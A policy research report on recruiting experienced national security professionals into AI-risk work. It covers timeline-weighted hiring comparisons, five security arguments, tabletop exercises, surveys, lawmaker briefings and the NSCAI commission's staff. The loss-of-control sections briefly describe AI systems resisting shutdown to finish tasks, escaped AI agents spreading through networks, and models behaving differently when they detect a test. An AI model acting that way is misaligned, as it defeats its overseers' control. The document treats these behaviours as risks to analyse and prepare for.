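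The essay then uses the dates of the most important decisions, some of which will come after AI arrives, instead of the date of its arrival. Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With these weights, the degree's advantage grows slightly. Finally, the essay triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The period before 2029 then carries 44% of the total weight, and the degree becomes much the worse choice.

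The same weights can be applied to recruiting. An experienced recruit hired now becomes useful at the end of 2027, and a new entrant at the end of 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the experienced recruit is at work for at least 65% of the leverage-weighted importance and the new entrant for 38%. Without the leverage weights, the figures are at least 52% for the experienced recruit and about 66% for the new entrant. Which of them is ahead then depends on how much of the importance after 2036 falls before the experienced recruit retires. The calculation therefore clearly favors the experienced recruit only when the leverage weights are used, and those weights have the weakest basis of any number in it. The essay took them from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong.

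Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general claim that people should prioritise scenarios where advanced AI arrives soon. Longer timelines give the field more time to grow, since money earns returns and researchers train other researchers. The paper reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mostly because a rushed transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. On that estimate, people should favour the short scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in it than in the longer one.

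Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once should plausibly focus on short timelines. It recommends that funders focus on medium timelines, because turning money into organisations and trained people takes time. It also rates outreach to students as much less valuable if full automation comes by 2027. Experienced professionals from outside the field fall between these groups, because they have the skills to act soon but lack the field context. The faster they learn it, the stronger the case for them to focus on short timelines. Forethought's note is explicitly rough, and its estimates of the value of different futures are very uncertain.

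A funder doesn't have to choose between senior hires and new entrants. Ord recommends that the community as a whole hedge against AI arriving early and also do work that will be useful if there is more time. A mixture makes sense because each additional recruit of the same kind adds less than the one before. A think tank's first former diplomat may change how it works, but a tenth would mostly compete with the other nine for meetings. If returns didn't diminish, the best plan would be to spend everything on whichever kind had the higher expected value, even with uncertain timelines.

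### AI tools, brief windows and mentors

AI may change the value of a new entrant long before it becomes transformative. Employers interviewed by MATS Research expected to need fewer people for junior technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected bad code that junior engineers often accepted. The equivalent in policy would be a junior analyst who uses a model to summarise a bill and doesn't notice that the summary names the wrong committee. This is only an analogy, since few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS Research also has not formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs held up. If junior jobs disappear, new entrants will take longer to become useful, and a ramp-up of eight years moves the break-even median to almost 12 years. But AI tutors and research assistants could equally shorten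 the ramp-up.

Policy also advances unevenly from year to year. The US government took several of its biggest steps on AI in June 2026 alone. If brief windows for policy change like this open at random and at a steady rate, the number a person can expect to work during is proportional to their useful years, so the comparison between senior hires and new entrants stays the same. It shifts towards senior hires only if the windows cluster in the next few years. Even then, someone hired in January 2026 who needed a year to ramp up would have missed June, so an employer that wants to be ready for a window has to hire before there is any sign of one.

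A field that spent all its money on senior hires would also have to decide who trains the next cohort. Technical organisations told MATS Research that they had funding and promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, and that each supervisor could take on only so many before quality fell. An experienced recruit could relieve some of this shortage. A former official can show a new analyst how to write a memo that a minister will read, or which agency to call first, but will still be learning the field context needed to teach someone to judge which AI risks matter most.

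Suppose one experienced recruit supervises two new entrants and cuts their ramp-up from five years to three. With a median timeline of 12 years, this adds about 3.2 useful years across the two entrants, or about 35% of the recruit's own 9.1. With a 4-year median, it adds 2.0 years, or about 45% of the recruit's own 4.4. Supervision is therefore worthwhile even if timelines are short, and an employer who hires a former official could reasonably include it in the job description.

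## Which arguments persuade national security and foreign policy professionals

A retired general or diplomat who could do useful work on AI within a year must first decide that AI is worth spending that time on. The organisations that try to convince such people rely mainly on five arguments, each about a way AI could endanger national security. Officials may accept a weak argument or dismiss a strong one, depending on whether it resembles a threat they already know.

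### The arguments and what they ask people to accept

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a short version of several of these arguments, based on a RAND paper he had written with a colleague. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with human-level or better ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote a longer version about superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all such tasks. In their simplest form, the five arguments run like this:

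| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attacks | Making a deadly pathogen or crippling a power grid takes rare skill. AI can supply the skill. Some people who lack it want to cause mass harm. | More people will be able to kill on a large scale, so governments should restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. |
| Stolen weights | Whoever copies a model's weights has the model. AI companies can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. | A rival can erase a lead by theft, so weights need the protection that military secrets get. |
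| Racing | States may believe that the first to build AGI gains a decisive advantage. None can see how close its rivals are. | Fear may lead a state to attack or cut corners, so rivals need ways to reassure or restrain one another. |
| Loss of control | Companies are building systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Nobody can guarantee what goals a highly capable system will have. Many goals are easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off. | An AI system could become an adversary with no state behind it, so governments should prevent this or prepare for it. |
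| Concentrated power | Rulers need many people's cooperation. AI could do those people's work. Few organisations will control the best systems. | A small group could seize power and keep it, so nobody should control such systems unchecked. |

To accept the argument that AI makes attacks easier, a counterterrorism official needs to change only one line in an assessment they could have written twenty years ago. The terrorists and their intentions stay the same, but their skills improve. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with AI. The disputed premise is that a lack of skill holds such groups back. Aum had also sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. An AI adviser might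 have pointed out the mistake, though it couldn't have supplied a deadlier strain. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.

Counter-intelligence officers should find the argument about stolen model weights even easier to accept, since they spend their careers stopping foreign intelligence services from stealing secrets. The new part is that a private company's file could matter as much as a weapons design, although a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

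The argument about racing works even if AGI is impossible, which is an unusual strength. Mitre points out that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology. If Beijing thinks Washington is a year away from a decisive weapon, it has a reason to act early, even if Washington is nowhere near having one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

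But a strategist who accepts these premises may conclude that their own country should race harder. A US congressional commission has proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that plan and propose deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such threats could escalate to war, especially if AI projects became so hard to hack that only missiles could stop them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree among themselves over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors. An organisation that recruits with this argument can't be sure which policy its recruits will favour.

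Some specialists doubt that there is a simple race. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered about 80 people from government, industry and research in the US Capitol. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records that several panellists thought rivalry between companies was driving progress more than any state strategy. They said China was putting more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries than on reaching AGI first.

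The argument about concentrated power is easy for officials to accept when it concerns a foreign dictator, but harder when it concerns leaders at home. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the workshop, lists global tyranny among six main risks. It calls for checks on chief executives and on political and military leaders at home, as well as on rival countries. Mitre's five problems include no similar risk. To accept the domestic version, an official has to see their own minister, or a company their agency buys from, as a possible threat. Intelligence services in democracies have good reasons not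 to investigate the ambitions of their own leaders, so there may be no obvious office to take up the concern.

### Why loss of control fits worst

Security analysts usually judge a threat by who the actor is, what it can do and what it intends. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) puts these questions under "threat" in a standard formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let the threat through, and consequence means the resulting harm. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, an analyst who finds no hostile actor gets a risk of zero, however terrible the harm would be.

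Loss of control can easily get that zero. It starts with a company's commercial product rather than an enemy. The abilities that would make the AI system dangerous may not exist yet. The system also may not intend harm in any ordinary sense, since it could resist being shut down simply because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. *Converging Risks* acknowledges that when the AI system is itself the danger, weak oversight can create the threat, so threat and vulnerability are no longer separate.

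Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control the least understood of the threats they discuss, and describe several ways it could happen. Someone could deliberately release a dangerous system, which is the easiest version for an analyst because a person starts it. AI systems that do AI research could improve one another faster than anyone could build safeguards. Or armies and companies could come to depend on automation so gradually that no single decision looked like a mistake. The last version has no attacker, so an intelligence agency would struggle to say what to watch for.

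Governments prepare for dangers that nobody intends, such as pandemics and false alarms in nuclear warning systems. Arguments about loss of control probably persuade more officials when they start from such dangers. At the Capitol forum, participants argued that the government wouldn't deploy an unreliable weapon and should hold AI to a similar standard. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) starts from uses that the military already wants, such as intelligence analysis and planning, and treats aligning AI with human intentions as a problem for those uses. A procurement officer can act on these arguments without having an opinion about superintelligence. The drawback is that an official who thinks only about reliability might miss that some AI models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Ordinary weapons testing assumes that a weapon behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

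### What happens in a tabletop exercise

Tabletop exercises let officials experience a threat they find hard to imagine. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about loss of control. In each run, at least ten people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The exercise took two hours and required no preparation.

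In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss the options their staffs have prepared and recommend a response. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide, and that their motives are unknown. They recommend a new response, and the facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first one.

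The players' answers depended on whether China or a rogue AI had launched the attack, as one would expect from people trained to identify the actor responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't prepare for a conflict with China and ask for its help at the same time. In the second turn, they wanted an analysis of the AI's psychology. Players in every run thought the government should set up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

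Having to advise the president for an hour without a plan may well affect an official more than an hour of slides, but Smith and colleagues do not report measuring players' views before or after the exercise. They designed it to find gaps in the government's preparations. The second turn also tells players that AI agents have escaped, so their responses show what they would do in that case, not how likely they think it is. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The rest were analysts, and RAND chose many of the officials because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. To test whether an exercise persuades anyone, the organisers could ask players the same questions beforehand, afterwards and some months later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had only read the scenario.

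The Ottawa workshop has the same limitation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three patterns of competition into 30 possible futures. They picked five for discussion, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Their report concludes that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, but it doesn't give the number of participants who believed this before or after the workshop.

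### Surveys and briefings

The best survey evidence is in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 111 current and former officials, military officers and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. It asked how likely they thought a catastrophe from loss of control was, and how much risk they would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. Most respondents rated the likelihood of catastrophe at least as high as the risk they would accept. The idea of setting a limit on acceptable risk comes from Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, would accept at most three chances in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

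This result doesn't show that most respondents think a catastrophe is likely. The majority includes someone who puts the risk at one in a million and would accept one in two million, as well as someone who puts it at 20% and would accept 5%. Other answers do suggest concern. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Respondents also preferred caution to speed and would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

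We can't tell from this survey what persuaded the respondents, or whether colleagues who don't follow AI would agree. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reports that 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A larger sample doesn't remove bias in who is invited or who agrees to answer, although Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, say in a foreword that they chose the sample size to keep the sample from leaning too far in either direction. FLI paid for the survey, as it did for the Capitol forum.

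Accounts of briefings offer more direct evidence of persuasion, but the audience is mostly legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures on behalf of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. About 80–85% of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes.

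García Martínez, a policy adviser with no special authority, found that opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction went badly because legislators then asked for proof. They responded better when shown a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called this risk a global priority, and allowed to read the names. One in three of the legislators then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign. This is evidence that authority gets people to listen, and many of the legislators probably had no other way to judge the claim. An intelligence analyst should be harder to persuade with a list of names, since the job involves asking how a source could know.

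Some listeners assumed that a model could scheme only if it were conscious or evil. Other objections had little to do with AI. One parliamentarian, for example, was confident that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking people who believe this whether boards always prevent harm.

lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Among those who had not already supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and declares the conflict of interest. The part of the statement about extinction only reports what scientists and company heads have said, so a legislator could sign that part without believing it. The next part does commit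 the signatory to a security claim, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and considers it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. That is about 45 a year with one or two parliamentary staff, while ControlAI gained about 94 a year with three. ControlAI was faster, but the number per staff member was similar. On the other hand, Zero Hour had about 75,000 registered supporters behind it, and its cause was already familiar.

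Legislators' signatures also don't mean a law will follow. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but bills from individual members very rarely pass, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. And legislators who are worried about AI may be worried about something other than superintelligence. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a US congressional roundtable on AI and American power at which one member raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and its energy use.

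### Kissinger, Mythos and the power of demonstrations

The best-known convert from foreign policy is Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State. In his *Atlantic* essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018), he recalls nearly skipping a session on AI at a transatlantic conference because the subject was outside his usual concerns. The speaker held his attention by opening with a description of a program that was about to challenge the world's best players of Go, a board game more complex than chess. Kissinger was struck that a machine could master the game by training itself. He later organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, and called for a presidential commission on AI.

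Kissinger kept working on AI for the rest of his life. In 2021 he published *The Age of AI* with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In October 2023, a month before he died at 100, he and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* for talks between the United States and China on AI arms control. The evidence for what changed his mind is his own account, written a few years later, and few officials get private tutorials from technology executives. Still, a game caught his attention before any forecast of catastrophe did. His first essay on AI was mostly about what would happen to human reason once people relied on machines whose conclusions they couldn't explain, a question that none of the five arguments covers.

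Mythos had a similar effect on many more people. In testimony in March 2025, Mitre had asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. About a year later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which fell short of that but had real hacking abilities. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about security before its release, according to Horizon, and Bessent called its abilities a "step function change". The Treasury had not had a major role in AI policy, but by June the White House had put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and had it helping to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities.

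To act on a forecast, an official has to trust someone's judgement about a system that doesn't exist yet. Once the system exists, the official can have the National Security Agency test it. Mythos also threatened the banks, which were already Bessent's responsibility, so he didn't need a theory of transformative AI to see why he should act. This response is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, because the government moved staff and authority. The evidence is still imperfect, because Horizon relies partly on press reports about who wanted what, and it also reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks delayed an earlier version of the order.

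Mythos mainly proved the argument about cheaper attacks, and the government's response was mostly about hacking. An official could accept all of this and still think loss of control was science fiction. That view became harder to hold later in 2026, after cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models.

By September, lawmakers on both sides were floating AI policy proposals amid growing concern about such incidents, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey closed before the incidents, but in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure they would have influenced the results. IST could test this by asking the same people the same questions again, though it would need to separate the effect of the incidents from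 everything else that happened in between.

Advocates who wait for demonstrations will persuade people late. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many others doubt it. Banks have some time to fix the software flaws a model finds, but a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen might first become apparent in an outbreak. In the most extreme loss-of-control scenarios, the convincing demonstration could be the disaster itself, so officials would have to act on forecasts to prevent it.

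### The sceptics' case

Many people find all this too speculative to justify a change of career. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes a camp that regards much of AI as a mirage. Its members think that flattering tests and selective demonstrations make AI look more general than it is, and that governments distracted by imagined superintelligence will neglect fraud, bias and systems that don't work. Another camp expects AI to be as important as electricity was, but to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Mythos is evidence against the first view but compatible with the second, since normal technologies can also be dangerous.

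Cass-Beggs and da Mota reply that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate. This argument is persuasive for measures that require little sacrifice, such as contingency plans and government experts who can test a model. Participants in the Capitol forum called these "no-regrets" actions because they would be worthwhile whether or not AGI arrived. It is less persuasive for the workshop report's most ambitious recommendation, that no one should build AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. A government would have to give up a great deal to enforce that, so it should want much stronger evidence first.

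Sceptics also suspect that talk of superintelligence helps the companies building it, because investors are drawn to a product that might be powerful enough to end the world. García Martínez heard this from parliamentarians, and would answer that scientists with no product to sell give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak about the risks, and some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies. These sacrifices are good evidence that they believe their warnings, though they could still be wrong.

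The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the suspicion very well either. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms usually lobby them about AI's benefits. The argument about racing is more obviously useful to companies. Hendrycks and colleagues describe opponents of regulation who say that any requirement on American developers would let China win. Schmidt and Wang also have business interests. Schmidt invests in technology companies, and Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier to AI developers and the US military, when *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

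The same suspicion applies to the people who warn about AI. FLI supported the survey and the forum, and donors long worried about extreme risks from AI, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave money to the RAND division that ran the exercises. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, a sceptical officer could fairly point out that people who hoped security professionals would be worried about AI risk funded most of the research on what those professionals think about it.

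Some doubts come from security professionals themselves. According to Cybersecurity Dive, respondents to the IST survey ranked AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws as the biggest cyber risk by a wide margin, but warned policymakers against focusing too much on what is unique about AI. They expected basic cybersecurity failures to be the biggest cause of stolen weights and even of loss of control. A veteran who believes only this much could still help an AI company with badly protected weights before forming an opinion about superintelligence.

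## How the National Security Commission on AI drew defence professionals into AI policy

Between 2019 and 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary US government body, put several dozen officials, military officers and lawyers to work on AI. They didn't need to have a view on superintelligence to join. They spent up to two years on the work, compared with the few hours that briefings and exercises take.

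### A temporary body with a narrow brief

Congress created the commission in the fiscal 2019 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The key lawmaker behind it was Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, according to AIP, a physics institute that follows science policy. When President Trump signed the act in August 2018, the White House (2018) issued a signing statement that welcomed the commission but complained that members of Congress would choose 12 of its 15 commissioners, although it was meant to sit in the executive branch.

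Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other commissioners were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. The act that created the commission gave it $10 million. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) judged that this was "probably not" enough to shape the future of AI.

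Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that it was created when Congress was hearing from Silicon Valley that a powerful technology was coming, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Because the mandate came from the armed services committees, he said, the commission concentrated on what national security agencies were doing with AI and what more they could do, rather than on AI for the benefit of humanity. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report records that the law did list the risks of military use and ethical concerns among the subjects to study, but they came after competitiveness, investment and the workforce.

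NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the first timetable, under which the final report was due in October 2020. The commissioners approved the 756-page report in March 2021.

### Borrowed staff and ready-made laws

In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government agencies for lending the commission civilian and military staff, and said that many of the full-time staff had stepped away from important jobs. In the US government such a loan is called a detail, and the person works elsewhere for a fixed time while keeping a post at the home agency. This makes changing subject much less risky for someone with twenty years in one profession. An Air Force colonel, for example, can work on AI for two years on full pay and go back if the work doesn't suit them.

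NSCAI's *Staff List* lists 44 people, plus interns and more than 50 outside contributors. Twenty-nine of the 44 worked in research and analysis, including an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. The outside contributors included Jack Shanahan, the general who later co-wrote the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of security professionals.

The staff made recommendations throughout the commission's work. They published an initial report in July 2019, interim reports that November and in October 2020, and two quarterly memos in between. With the final report they supplied draft laws and draft executive orders. A congressional committee that likes an idea can put it into the next defence bill with little extra work if the legal text is already written. Congress adopted some of the recommendations in the defence act for fiscal 2021, before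 the final report was out. The staff then spent the commission's remaining months pressing for the rest.

By 2024 Bajraktari counted more than 50 pieces of legislation based on the final report. The most visible was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. This is his own count, and chip subsidies had many other supporters, but even half that number would be a remarkable return on $10 million. It also shows the value of experienced staff, because a team of new entrants could have written much of the analysis but would have found it harder to get it into a defence bill.

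### What the final report said about risk

The report was mainly about winning the AI competition. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States must win this competition, which was intensifying its rivalry with China. They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, asked for $40 billion for research, and called the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to using AI for national security. The contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists 16 chapters, the last eight under the title "Winning the Technology Competition". Judging by the summaries on that page, only chapters 4 and 7 are mainly about AI systems that fail or act in unintended ways.

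In NSCAI's report, Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, comes closest to AI risk policy. The commissioners worried that AI-enabled weapons could start or widen a war by accident. A system might malfunction, two rival systems that nobody had tested against each other might interact unexpectedly, or a person or machine might misread a signal. Because such systems act quickly, commanders would have less time to stop the fighting from spreading. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to test their weapons less carefully than the United States does.

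The commissioners recommended that the United States state publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to say the same. They thought such promises could help even though nobody could verify them, because a government that believes its rivals are keeping people in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions. They also wanted talks with both countries about how AI could destabilise a crisis, and suggested an agreement on autonomous weapons modelled on the one the American and Soviet navies made in 1972 to avoid incidents at sea.

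Later policy has matched the nuclear recommendation fairly well. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control such decisions. Many others had asked for this, and the commissioners described it as existing American policy, so their share of the credit is unclear.

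The commissioners opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, and checking compliance would mean letting foreign inspectors read a weapon's code at short notice, which no military would accept. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to sign and then cheat, so a ban would bind only the countries that kept their word. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* noted both the commission's rejection of a ban and its warning about escalation. The commissioners did ask the Defense and Energy departments to work on verification, for example by having weapons keep tamper-evident records that inspectors could spot-check. An arms-control veteran could have moved into AI policy to do this work.

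NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the published summary of Chapter 7, on reliability, warns that if AI systems don't work as designed, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't pay for them. It treats safety as a condition for adoption, but its advice is sound. The commissioners thought that the usual ways of testing weapons and software could not give enough assurance about AI, and that the government needed entirely new ones. They found that only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI, while in other national security agencies people typically did the job part-time and as volunteers.

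Groups that worried about extreme risks had a chance to ask for more. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley research centre on AI safety answered the commission's call for comments. GCRI, FLI and CHAI's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) used the language of defence throughout, and quoted Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, on the accidents that complex and opaque technologies will produce. A comparison of some of their requests with what the commissioners recommended shows how far that language got them:

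| What the three groups asked for | What the commissioners recommended |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI that has any control over nuclear weapons | A public statement that only people can authorise nuclear use |
| Talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Talks with Russia and China on AI and crisis stability |
| Pentagon incentives that put safety ahead of speed | New testing methods, though they judged existing Pentagon procedures capable of fielding safe autonomous weapons |
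| A study of international rules on autonomous weapons, including a possible ban | Opposition to a ban |
| White House staff to coordinate AI policy across agencies | A White House council on technological competitiveness |
| Particular attention to AGI in intelligence forecasts | Nothing on AGI in chapter 4 or the summary of chapter 7 |

The groups did best on issues that were already military concerns, such as accidental nuclear war, and AGI was not one of them. Chapter 4 does contain the phrase "loss of control", but in a passage about keeping weapons out of the wrong hands. The report also appeared 20 months before ChatGPT, when few people in government took AGI seriously, so the gap is little evidence of hostility.

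### Where the staff went

Many of the commission's senior staff stayed together. In October 2021 Bajraktari launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private think tank, with Schmidt and Work. Its model was a project Henry Kissinger ran for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s on how America should organise itself against the Soviet Union.

The biographies in SCSP's *Who We Are*, together with Bajraktari's own, can be matched against the commission's staff list:

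| Team at the commission | Staff | Later at SCSP | Missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive staff | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Legislative affairs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Senior advisers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Research and analysis | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Operations and legal | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 13 | 31 |

One of the 13 is a match by name only. A former intern also works at SCSP, but is not in the table.

Six of the 13 have backgrounds in defence, diplomacy or the White House's national security staff. Five were lawyers or had worked for Congress, and the other two came from government communications and private business. Six of the biographies give careers of 20 years or more. Some people came from fields far from AI. Joe Wang had been the National Security Council's director for Russia and is now SCSP's vice president for global affairs. Rama Elluru was a judge at the US patent office, which lent her to the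 commission. At the commission she worked on responsible AI and intellectual property, and she now leads SCSP's work on governance and intellectual property. Tara Rigler had run communications for the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land.

Elluru is the only one of the 13 whose current job description mentions AI governance, and none of the 13 descriptions mentions safety or catastrophic risk. Most of the others manage the organisation, deal with Congress or build partnerships. SCSP's other staff have titles such as director for defence, director for intelligence and associate director for AI adoption. So for the people whose later careers can be traced, the commission led mainly to work on AI adoption and competition with China.

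This sample leans heavily towards SCSP because it comes from SCSP's own website. It omits anyone who joined SCSP and left, and everyone who went back to an agency or on to a company. The gap is widest for the researchers, who had spent their days studying AI, and 26 of them are missing. If ten of those 26 had gone to work on preventing accidents with military AI, the answer would be quite different. Tracing the remaining 31 names through public biographies could settle the question fairly easily.

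Even a full trace of people's careers wouldn't show how many would have moved into AI anyway. The commission's chief of staff, Michael Gable, came from the Defense Innovation Board, and its operations director, Angela Ponmakha, from the Defense Innovation Unit. Both offices exist to bring new technology into the Pentagon, which already had a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so Gable and Ponmakha might well have worked on AI within a year or two without the commission. A move into AI policy from the Bureau of Land Management seems less likely without it. The best comparison would be with people whom agencies offered to the commission but who stayed in their existing jobs, if anyone kept a list.

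### Bajraktari and Matheny

Bajraktari is the clearest case of a defence professional whom the commission turned into an AI specialist. According to SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari*, he joined the Defense Department in 2010 and was country director for Afghanistan and then India. He later worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for Work when he was deputy secretary, and as chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser. None of these jobs was mainly about AI. He brought the commission experience of running a senior official's office and a long list of contacts. Work, whom he calls his closest mentor, was his superior at the Pentagon, vice chair of the commission and then an adviser to SCSP, and an outside recruiter would struggle to reproduce that kind of relationship.

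Bajraktari is sincerely interested in AI, but mostly in using it. On the podcast he compared AI to electricity and nuclear weapons, and said that America would fall behind if it failed to master it. He expected soldiers and analysts to work alongside AI systems for about three years. He thought the systems would probably then take the lead because they would be better and faster, while people organised and prioritised their work from the background. Bajraktari presented this as an advantage, whereas many people in AI risk policy would see it as the problem. In the same interview, however, he argued that the government should buy chips for universities so that they could test models for safety.

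Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had moved into national security from work on extinction risk. He published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007 and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI later began. He then spent about a decade at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and became its director. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. He took a senior technology post in the Biden White House in 2021 and became president of RAND in 2022. RAND later produced the exercises on loss of control and Mitre's paper on five problems.

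The commission didn't draw Matheny into AI risk, since he had already been in the field for over a decade. It may have helped him in Washington, but as a former IARPA director he already had strong credentials. His career is better evidence for Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility through long service. The commission wrote mostly about competition, although Matheny had a long-standing concern about extinction. Fourteen other commissioners had to agree to the text, and most of them had joined for different reasons.

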